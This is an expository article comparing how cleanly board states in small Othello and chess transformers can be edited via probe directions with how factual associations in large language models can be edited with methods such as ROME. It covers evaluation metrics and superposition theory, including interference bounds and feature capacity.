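# Superposition and clean edits: board states in small game models compared with facts in large language models

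## Board edits, fact edits and what makes an edit clean

Model editing means changing something that a trained neural network represents or recalls, without retraining the network from scratch. Researchers use it to correct outdated facts in large language models. They also use it to test claims about where a network stores a piece of information, since someone who knows the location should be able to change that piece with a small calculation and predict the result. The main difficulty is changing the target without disturbing anything else. The amount of unintended change appears to differ a lot between kinds of model.

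Small networks that play board games look easier to edit cleanly. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips every opposing disc that it traps in a straight line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal next moves from the earlier ones. Partway through a game, they added a vector to the network's internal state so that one disc counted as the other player's, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the vector and 0.10 with it.

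A fact edit starts from a language model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". *counterfact tracing*, a dataset of editing test cases on the Hugging Face site, pairs this prompt about the French actress with the false answer "English". An editor alters the model's weights until "English" becomes the more likely answer, and must then check what the model now gives for other native speakers of French. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) inserted false facts like this into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning (a little further training on the new fact) succeeded on the target every time, but the right answer was still the more likely one on only 10.3% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 83.0% before the edit. With their own method, the figure was 78.9%.

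One explanation for the trouble with facts is superposition. A language model has to keep far more features than its layers have dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions, and a change to one feature also affects others. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this the fundamental reason why long series of fact edits fail. But board edits and fact edits also differ in other ways, including which part of the network the editor changes and what counts as success, and those differences have to be understood before the failures can be attributed to superposition.

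### Activations, weights and directions

Both kinds of model are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole moves in Othello-GPT. At each token position it maintains a running vector, the residual stream. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds two things to it:

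stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger hidden one, a nonlinear function damps some of its entries and passes others, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

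The stream's width, m, is the number of entries in it. Every layer reads from the same m numbers and adds to them, so everything the network computes about a position has to share them.

A feature is a property of the input or the world that the network represents, such as "square C4 holds my disc". If the representation is linear, the network writes the feature's value along a vector called the feature direction. To find such features, researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the stream by a matrix and picks the option with the highest score. For Othello, the options for each square are mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. The vector that a probe or a later layer uses to read a feature is called the readout direction. It can differ from the feature direction because a good readout direction must also ignore everything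 else in the stream. Nanda and colleagues still use their probe's readout directions to write to the stream, and this works for Othello.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 60 moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two chess models of the same width trained on 16 million human games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. They read a game as a string of characters in standard chess notation and predict the next character. Othello-GPT should also have about 25 million parameters, because it has the same depth and width as the smaller chess model.

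Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes one input, and they disappear when the run ends. Weights are the entries of its matrices, which training fixes and which take part in every run. A board edit changes activations:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream, p is the probe's vector for the state the editor wants on the square, and α sets the strength of the edit. To delete a chess piece, Karvonen subtracts the vector for that piece on that square. The edit lasts only for that run, so it cannot affect other games. A fact edit changes the model's weights, often those of a single feed-forward matrix, so it stays in force for every later prompt, including prompts unrelated to the fact.

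Editing activations and editing weights are closely related. Karvonen points out that adding the same vector to a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds on every input, has an equivalent effect. A bias is a weight, so leaving the change in place would delete the same pawn from every game. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, edits weights but starts with activations. It searches for an output of one middle feed-forward layter that, at the last token of the subject's name, makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the layer's second matrix so that the hidden vector produced by the subject's name, the key, retrieves this output, the value. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) Much of the risk to other facts comes from changing this matrix, since the keys of all other subjects also pass through it.

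### Five tests

A clean edit changes its target and everything that follows from the target, and nothing else. An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

| Test | Board edit | Fact edit |
|---|---|---|
| The target changes | The square takes its new state | The model prefers the new answer, also when the question has other wording |
| Its consequences change | The right moves become legal or illegal | Answers that depend on the edited fact follow it |
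| Unrelated content stays | The other squares keep their states | Similar subjects, and the subject's other properties, keep their answers |
| Several edits combine | More than one square changes in the same position | Many edits accumulate in the same weights |
| General ability survives | The model still plays the game | The model still writes fluent text and copes with other tasks |

For the games, one kind of measurement covers most of the first three rows. Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 test cases. Where the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Both lists have N entries, so each illegal move included leaves a legal one out, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors per case therefore means that at most about one case in twenty contained any error. In each of 5,000 positions,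 Karvonen deleted a piece that the model was about to move, drew five moves from the model's predicted probabilities, and reported the share that were legal on the altered board (the legal-move rate). For the larger model, this rate rose from 40.5% without the edit to 92.0% with it.

Neither number directly measures changes to the other squares. A disturbance in a far corner doesn't affect the score unless it affects a likely move, and Karvonen's pictures of the probe readings do show the remaining pawns becoming less distinct after one is deleted. Both experiments also change only one square per test, so they leave the question in the fourth row unanswered.

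Fact editing has a longer list of scores, most of which come from Meng and colleagues. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score tests prompts about other subjects with the same old object, such as the Louvre, and is the percentage on which the model still gives the old object a higher probability than the new one. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) makes this test harder by stating the edit first, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score is enough to pull down. They also track fluency with a measure that falls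 when the model starts to repeat itself.

Most of the questions come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Each record in zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) holds a true fact, a rewording and an unrelated question drawn at random. Meng and colleagues found the unrelated question almost useless for detecting damage. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, got 24.2% of these questions right before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven methods, although some of those methods badly damaged its answers about similar subjects. So they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects. These neighbours were chosen to lie close to the original subject inside the model, where spillover is most likely. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbourhood prompts concern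 the Turkish Red Crescent and other organisations based in Ankara.

Neither dataset scores consequences directly. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, supplied RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with six kinds of follow-up question. Their example gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the six concern things that should change:

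- Prince should become Nicholas's sibling, since the relation is symmetric.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Nicholas's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Nicholas.
- The same should hold under the name Prince Roger Nelson.

The other two concern facts that should not change. Tyka Nelson is still his sister, and his mother is still the same person. Three popular editing methods did poorly on most of these tests across five language models. Putting the new fact into the prompt did best, which matters for the comparison with games because, like a board edit, it changes no weights.

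*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of steps in a question grows, based on earlier tests with two, three and four steps. One chain in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) leads from the world's tallest building to its location, so an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building should also change the location.

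Hu and colleagues report that a model becomes unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, ROME's successor for bulk edits.

### What ought to change

All of these scores depend on a list of what an edit should and should not affect. For a flipped disc, the list is easy to write. If C4 changes hands, some moves become legal and others illegal, so an edit that left the predictions unchanged would have failed, and the changed moves do not count as side effects. Judged against the original board, Karvonen's larger model made legal moves 99.9% of the time before a deletion and 85.4% of the time after it. Part of that drop is an expected result of the edit, because it includes moves that are legal on the altered board, such as a queen moving to the square where the deleted pawn used to stand.

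Othello-GPT is an unusually favourable case for judging edits, even among games. Its training games consist of legal moves picked at random with equal probability, so the rules determine the complete correct output after any edit, with equal probability for every legal move and zero for the rest. Karvonen's chess models, however, learned from human players. Losing a pawn changes a player's good moves as well as the legal ones, and the rules of chess don't determine how the probability should shift among them.

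A board edit can also conflict with the game's history. The altered board may be one that no legal game could reach, and the moves in the input still describe the original game. Othello-GPT separately represents which discs the latest move flipped, and it is not obvious whether an edit to a disc should change that representation too. These problems are small because a scorer can compute the legal moves from the altered board alone, except for castling and en passant captures in chess, and two scorers will get the same answer.

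Suppose an edit changes a person's birthplace from Paris to Frankfurt. The country of birth must become Germany, but it is much less clear that the native language must become German. Most people born in Frankfurt grow up with German, so a model with no other information about the person should favor it. But many grow up with another language, and if the model has other evidence that this person's first language is French, the edit does not refute that evidence. Readers will disagree about whether a switch to German is a sound inference or a side effect.

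Meng and colleagues ran nearly this experiment, with the edit that Garth Knox is native to Frankfurt. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was born in Frankfurt and studied philosophy at its university. GPT-J, after the same edit, wrote that his parents are from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. Meng and colleagues count both as successes, although only the first text has him born in Frankfurt. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL instead produced a third biography, in which the family came to Germany as refugees in the 1980s. The edit does not specify which of these stories should follow. In a different test, they edited the model to make Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, then prompted it about the language people speak in the twin city. All three raters preferred the text that went on to mention the Chinese, so in this case the language did change with the city, as expected.

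Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model has to add, change or delete to reflect the state of the world after the edit. This definition seems right, but a false statement is often compatible with more than one state of the world. In their example, Rome moves from Italy to France, and they list the language spoken in Rome among the facts that change. But a city can keep its language for centuries after it passes to another country, so what Romans would speak depends on when and how France acquired Rome. Cohen and colleagues wrote the logical rules by hand for each relation and tested only facts within two steps of the edit. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it means that the people who built it decided which changes count as consequences and which as side effects.

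Some editing failures are not open to this kind of dispute. A ROME edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, even though the second should clearly follow from the first.

### Problems with the scores

Even when researchers agree on what an edit should leave unchanged, the usual scores measure it poorly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any edit, on 2,000 of the zsRE questions meant to reveal damage to unrelated knowledge. The model's answer agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of them. A question the model could not answer before the edit is of little use for testing whether the edit destroyed the answer. Within that third, the output matched the reference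 text exactly in about 0.5% of cases, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A more forgiving score, the share of matching tokens, barely distinguished the questions the model could answer (40.6%) from those it could not (37.6%).

The forgiving score relies on teacher forcing, where the scorer gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each next one. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

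CounterFact's neighbourhood score, by contrast, is too easy to pass, because it compares only the old answer with the new one. If the edit to Danielle Darrieux makes the model give Montesquieu's native language as Portuguese, the score shows no harm as long as French stays more probable than English. Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and measuring how far the edit shifts the model's predicted probabilities on a question. In their experiments, this kind of measure correlates with the strength of the safeguards that editing methods apply to unrelated knowledge, whereas the older scores correlate with it only weakly. The new measure still has the border problem, because somebody has to decide which questions are unrelated.

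Success rates on the target fact also fall under stricter testing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models on questions they had got wrong, then let them answer freely, without teacher forcing and without cutting the output at the length of the correct answer. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, where earlier publications had reported about 96%. On the same edits, ROME scored 95.5% under the old procedure and 58.5% under the new one. GRACE, which adds a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then added wrong information. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

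They also found only minor side effects when they made one edit at a time, a lesser result that may matter more for the question of isolation. It would mean that a single fact edit fails more often on its own target than on its surroundings. However, I would not rely heavily on this result, because the questions about unrelated facts in their new dataset come from zsRE, the source that Liu and colleagues later found so insensitive.

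Both studies also used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handle ripple effects better.

The ranking of editing methods can change with the metric and the number of edits per batch, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) show in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They also show that the string matching favoured in newer datasets tends to count wrong answers as right. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) responds by treating free generation as a core measure and adding a score for general capabilities. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that all such tests look at surface text and none verifies that the new knowledge has replaced the old inside the model, a problem that better scoring of answers cannot fix.

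After a board edit, researchers can at least use a probe to read all 64 squares. But the Othello score is also lenient, because the scorer takes exactly N moves, where N is the number of legal moves. This helps the model in much the same way as cutting a language model's answer at the correct length. Karvonen's chess test samples moves freely and gives no such help. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between the near-perfect Othello result and the 92% in chess.

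## Superposition: how many features a layer can hold and what overlap costs

A layer of width m can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some feature directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature then picks up part of another. The inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, measures this overlap. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

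Most of the theory describes a layer as a weighted sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … (d terms in all)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value. On any one input, only k of the d values are nonzero. Trained networks fit this description only approximately. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions.

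Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that a set of features is in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder (a function from x back to the feature values) recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance. They score recovery by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so a perfect decoder scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Without the recovery condition, a thousand random directions in a plane would count as superposition, even though no decoder could recover a thousand values from two numbers. Some decoders are more powerful than others, so anyone claiming superposition has to specify the kind of decoder. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder is enough and non-linear otherwise.

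Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and this can happen with or without superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) notes that rotating the feature directions can produce such neurons. Suppose two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron carries one of them. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. A probe can therefore read each feature exactly, and an edit along one direction doesn't change the other feature. Mixed neurons also appear in models that have enough dimensions to give every feature its own, because random starting weights can lead several features to end up on the same neuron. So a neuron in Othello-GPT that responded to both C4 and F6 would not show that an edit to C4 disturbs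 F6.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example of superposition, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so x = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

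This decoder is exact if neither feature is on or if only one is. If both are on, x is 0 and the decoder reports that both are off. That happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. A linear decoder does much worse, with an R² of at most 1/2 for either feature however rare the features are, because each contributes half of the variance of x. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

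Sharing the dimension is often better than giving it to one feature. If a layer stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its total squared error is p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. If the layer instead outputs the second feature's average, sharing has the lower error only when p is below 1/3.

Adding the first feature's direction, which means adding 1 to x, should switch that feature on. If both features were off, x becomes 1 and the decoder reports the first on and the second off, which is a clean edit. If the second feature was on, x goes from −1 to 0 and the decoder reports both off, so the edit has erased the second feature without turning on the first. Adding 2 instead turns the first feature on but still erases the second, because no value of x makes this decoder report both on. With p = 0.01, the second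 feature is already on in one edit in a hundred.

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained networks on larger versions of this problem. Each network compresses d feature values into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct them using a ReLU and a bias for each feature. When features are rare enough, the network learns to represent more than m of them, often arranging their directions in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. In a triangle, three directions share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. One active feature of size t then gives a reading of t along its own direction and −t/2 along the other two, and the ReLU removes the negative readings. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and x is zero, the same as when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs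 apart.

The number of features such a network stores depends on more than its width. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where 70 of the features had a much smaller amplitude than the rest. With features active on about a tenth of inputs, models trained in the ordinary way kept all 100. Models trained on inputs slightly altered to confuse them kept only the 30 strong ones. This is a small experiment by one researcher, but it shows that a layer can store far fewer features than are available to it.

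### Features that occur together

These toy models mostly use independent features, for which interference is only an error to suppress. Real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, and the overlap helped. For example, "December" in a passage raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right, so the direction for "Christmas" doesn't have to supply the whole reading. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as researchers had already found in language models.

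This arrangement is favoured when a layer is very narrow for the number of features, and when training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If every feature has its own direction of about length 1 and the ReLU filters out interference, the squared weights add up to about d. If the network instead stores only the m main patterns of co-occurrence, they add up to m. In a synthetic test with 12 features correlated in a ring, the network arranged the features in a ring when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and in perpendicular directions when it had 12.

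Even useful overlap can make an edit less clean. Adding "December" to the representation of a passage also raises "Christmas", although Christmas does not follow from December. The overlap reflects a reasonable guess about what else is true, so interference will be greatest for edits that go against the usual pattern, such as Christmas in July, and most counterfactual edits are of this kind.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

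Scherlis and colleagues describe crowding through feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. For directions of length 1,

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + sum of squared overlaps with all other features)

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. Each feature has capacity 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. The capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most m, so their average cannot exceed m/d.

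A feature's share of dimensions can be far from the average. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, the features that matter most to the training objective each get a full dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share. Features share dimensions only if they have high kurtosis, meaning that they are near their mean value most of the time and far from it occasionally. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on in fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. The model has independent features and a quadratic activation function, so the exact threshold will not carry over to a transformer. But the general pattern would allow a clean edit of an important feature even in a very crowded layer.

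The minimum total overlap follows from a short argument. Write the inner products of all d directions in a square table. The diagonal holds d ones, because each direction has length 1. The table's rank, the number of rows that are independent of one another, is at most m, because the vectors have only m entries. For any such table, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by the rank, which is d²/m. Taking away the d ones on the diagonal gives

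total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

For each feature, that is an average of at least d/m − 1. Dividing the total by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound, a minimum for the largest overlap in the layer:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

As d grows, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√m, while the average summed overlap keeps growing in proportion to d.

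### What an edit does to the other readings

Suppose the reading of feature j is the inner product of x with its readout direction vⱼ, and an editor adds αwᵢ to the stream in order to change feature i. The new reading of feature j is

vⱼ·(x + αwᵢ) = vⱼ·x + α(vⱼ·wᵢ)

so the side effect is α(vⱼ·wᵢ). It depends on the strength of the edit and on one overlap, between the readout direction of the feature that should stay the same and the feature direction of the one that changes. The feature values do not appear in it. For a linear readout, the side effect is therefore the same in an Othello opening with four discs on the board as in an endgame with sixty.

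Editing one feature need not change the reading of another, even when their directions overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with a feature for cats and one for happiness. Suppose their directions in a plane are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. The readout directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Adding (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happiness reading unchanged.

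The same example shows the risk of editing along a readout direction. To raise the cat reading by 1 along (1, −0.75), the editor has to add 0.64 times that vector, which lowers the happiness reading by 0.6. Garg and colleagues construct a much more extreme case, in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, as do all the readout directions, yet every readout works well. In one version, different readout directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and an edit along one of them moves every other reading by about 0.9 times as much as the target reading. They also prove that this cannot happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readouts are accurate, because each feature's direction must then nearly match its readout direction. Edits along probe directions succeed in Othello-GPT, which suggests that its probes come close to meeting these conditions.

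Better readout directions can reduce side effects only to a limited extent. When features outnumber dimensions, the argument behind the Welch bound also applies to a table of the overlaps vⱼ·wᵢ, as long as each readout responds at full strength to its own feature, because the diagonal again holds d ones and the rank is again at most m. So for edits of strength 1, the squared side effects on all other readings add up to at least d/m − 1, averaged over the edited features, whatever linear readouts the later layers use.

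### Noise from the active features

Even without an edit, interference adds noise to readings. The reading of feature j contains a term fₗ(vⱼ·wₗ) for every other active feature l. The size of this noise does depend on k.

The noise is easy to estimate if feature directions are random, have length 1, and also serve as the readout directions. The squared inner products of a unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. Overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, so for k active features of size 1, the variances add up to k/m and the typical noise is √(k/m). Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives the same variance and finds that a normal distribution predicts the failure rates in simulations well when failures are rare. Transformers rescale the stream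 before each layer reads it, but this changes signal and interference by the same factor.

An edit of strength 1 adds the same interference as one more active feature. A network that still works when an input activates feature i should therefore still work when an editor activates it, unless the edit is much stronger than the feature's natural values or creates a combination of features that training did not prepare the network to handle.

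The width a layer needs depends on whether the readouts must work for every combination of active features or only for most of them. Garg and colleagues prove that a single linear decoder accurate on every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features cannot produce an error above ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width reaches about (k²/ε²) log d. The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. In any narrower layer, some readout overlaps substantially with at least 2k features, and at least k of those overlaps have the same sign. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not change the growth rate, because some combination of features still produces an error, as the two active features do in the one-dimensional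 example. For a fixed k, however, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of x needs a width proportional only to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

On a typical input, positive and negative contributions to interference partly cancel. Vompa shows that if the active features are chosen without regard to the random directions, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) is enough to keep all interference below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k instead of k². The proof assumes random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

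### Three cases in numbers

Othello needs 128 feature directions, two for each of its 64 squares, because a square that is neither mine nor yours is empty. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, which gives 768 combinations of piece and square, with at most 32 active at once. Nobody has a reliable count for language models, so the last column of the table uses illustrative figures of a million features with 100 active. The width in that column, 4,096, is common among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

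| | Othello: 128 features, width 512 | Chess: 768 features, width 512 | Language model: 1,000,000 features, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 0.25 | 1.5 | 244 |
| Lowest possible value of the largest overlap | 0 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Lowest average of summed squared overlaps per feature | 0 | 0.5 | 243 |
| Highest average capacity | 1 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Typical noise with random directions | 0 if the directions are perpendicular | 0.25 (32 active) | 0.16 (100 active) |

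The language model has about 160 times as many features per dimension as the chess model, but its largest overlap can be smaller. The ranking is the same for random directions, where Vompa's tail bound implies that, with 99% probability, an edit of strength 1 moves no other reading by more than 0.22 in the chess model and 0.10 in the language model. In terms of how far any single reading moves, the language model's greater width more than makes up for its extra features.

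Adding up the side effects reverses the order, with a total of 243 for the language model and 0.5 for the game model. Both edits change the stream by the same amount, one vector of length 1. The language model's total is larger because a million overlapping readouts each pick up a small part of that vector, so the sum counts the same change about 244 times. A shift of 0.016 in each of a million features may do nothing if later layers ignore small readings, but the result could be large if those layers add many readings together and the shifts happen to line up.

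Noise gives a similarly mixed result. Suppose a readout reports a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With noise of 0.25, it would falsely report about 2.3% of the inactive chess features, or 17 of 736. With noise of 0.16, it would falsely report only 0.07% of the language model's inactive features, but that comes to nearly 700 false reports alongside 100 true ones. Neither layer is wide enough for Vompa's guarantee, which requires a width of about 3,100 for the chess model and 15,300 for the language model at a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%. The worst-case theorem doesn't help at these sizes, because its upper bound requires more dimensions than there are features and its lower bound applies only to much sparser inputs. A real network that reads its features reliably must be doing better than random directions and simple thresholds, perhaps by using correlations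 between features.

An edit's side effects also add to the noise from active features. A reading can shift only so far before a later layer treats it differently, and the noise uses up some of that margin before any edit. A small side effect that is harmless on an input with few active features can therefore change the answer on an input with many.

Whether an edit can be clean depends on more than the number of features in the layer. If features outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, but the count sets only a minimum for the layer as a whole. The outcome of a particular edit depends on its strength, how much its direction overlaps with the readout directions that later layers use, and how much margin the affected readings have left. Overlaps with related features matter most, because training may have favored placing those features close together. For the game models, researchers can measure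 many of these overlaps directly. For a fact edit, they also need to measure the overlap between different subjects' keys, which affects how much of the change reaches each subject.

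## How Othello models store the board and how well it can be edited

The board takes 128 feature directions and Othello-GPT has a width of 512, so the model has room to store every square without overlap, though it may not do so. The first probing experiments suggested that the network doesn't store the board along directions at all, which would make it hard to explain how adding a vector could change one square.

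### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

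Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network tracks the board. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, so the team concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

The problem was that the squares were labelled by colour. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

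The labels matter for linear probes because a disc's colour is the product of two quantities. Let s be 1 if a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 if it holds an opposing disc. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1. Even if the stream stores s and t along separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes did this. The network has little need to compute the absolute colour, since the rules for legal moves are the same for both players.

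The 75% is close to what a probe would score by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc at random. About 53% of the squares in the data of Li and colleagues are empty, and adding half of the other 47% gives 76.5%. Garg (2026), an independent researcher, makes the same point in *How High Is 0.6?* by computing a floor for each probe, the score possible from simple information in the move list. For black, white and empty, the linear probe scores 0.745, below the 0.762 possible from knowing where players have placed discs. For mine, yours and empty, the probe scores 0.986 against a floor of 0.803. So the network does work out who owns each disc, but the probe's score is less impressive compared with a floor of 80% than with the 33% expected from random guessing.

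Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Using the model's activations right after the first layer's attention step, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc takes more layers, since a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board. Accuracy in classifying each square as empty or held by one player or the other reaches 99% only in the middle layers.

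### How many dimensions the board takes

A linear probe has three readout directions per square, one for each state, or 192 in all. Adding the same number to a square's three scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the directions matter, and two of these are independent. Nanda used mine minus yours, and empty minus the average of the other two, which gives 128 directions for the 64 squares. Only 124 are needed, because the four centre squares start the game with discs on them and can never be empty, so they need one direction each.

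Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. An ordinary probe learns "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" as separate vectors, with nothing to indicate that both concern C4. Their tensor product probe instead builds each readout from a vector for the square and a vector for the state:

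1. Every square s gets a square embedding rₛ, a learned list of 52 numbers.
2. Each of the three states c gets a colour embedding f꜀, a list of 2 numbers. ("Colour" here means mine, yours or empty.)
3. A learned matrix M maps the 512 entries of the stream to a table B with 52 rows and 2 columns, the binding matrix.
4. The score for state c on square s is rₛᵀB f꜀, which means weighting the rows of B by the square embedding and the columns by the colour embedding, then adding everything up.

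In the ideal case, B is a sum of 64 small tables, one for each square. Each table is the product of the square's embedding and the embedding of its current state. The score for C4 then contains a term from C4 and a term from every other square, each of which is multiplied by the inner product of that square's embedding and C4's. If the square embeddings are perpendicular, only the term from C4 remains.

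With 64 numbers per square, the probe can copy the ordinary linear probe, and its directions match the ordinary ones almost perfectly. With 52, it still reads about 99% of squares correctly, which leaves an average of about 0.64 wrong squares per 64-square board. The binding matrix then has only 104 entries, so 104 linear measurements of the stream, about a fifth of its width, are enough to recover nearly the whole board. High accuracy requires at least two numbers per state.

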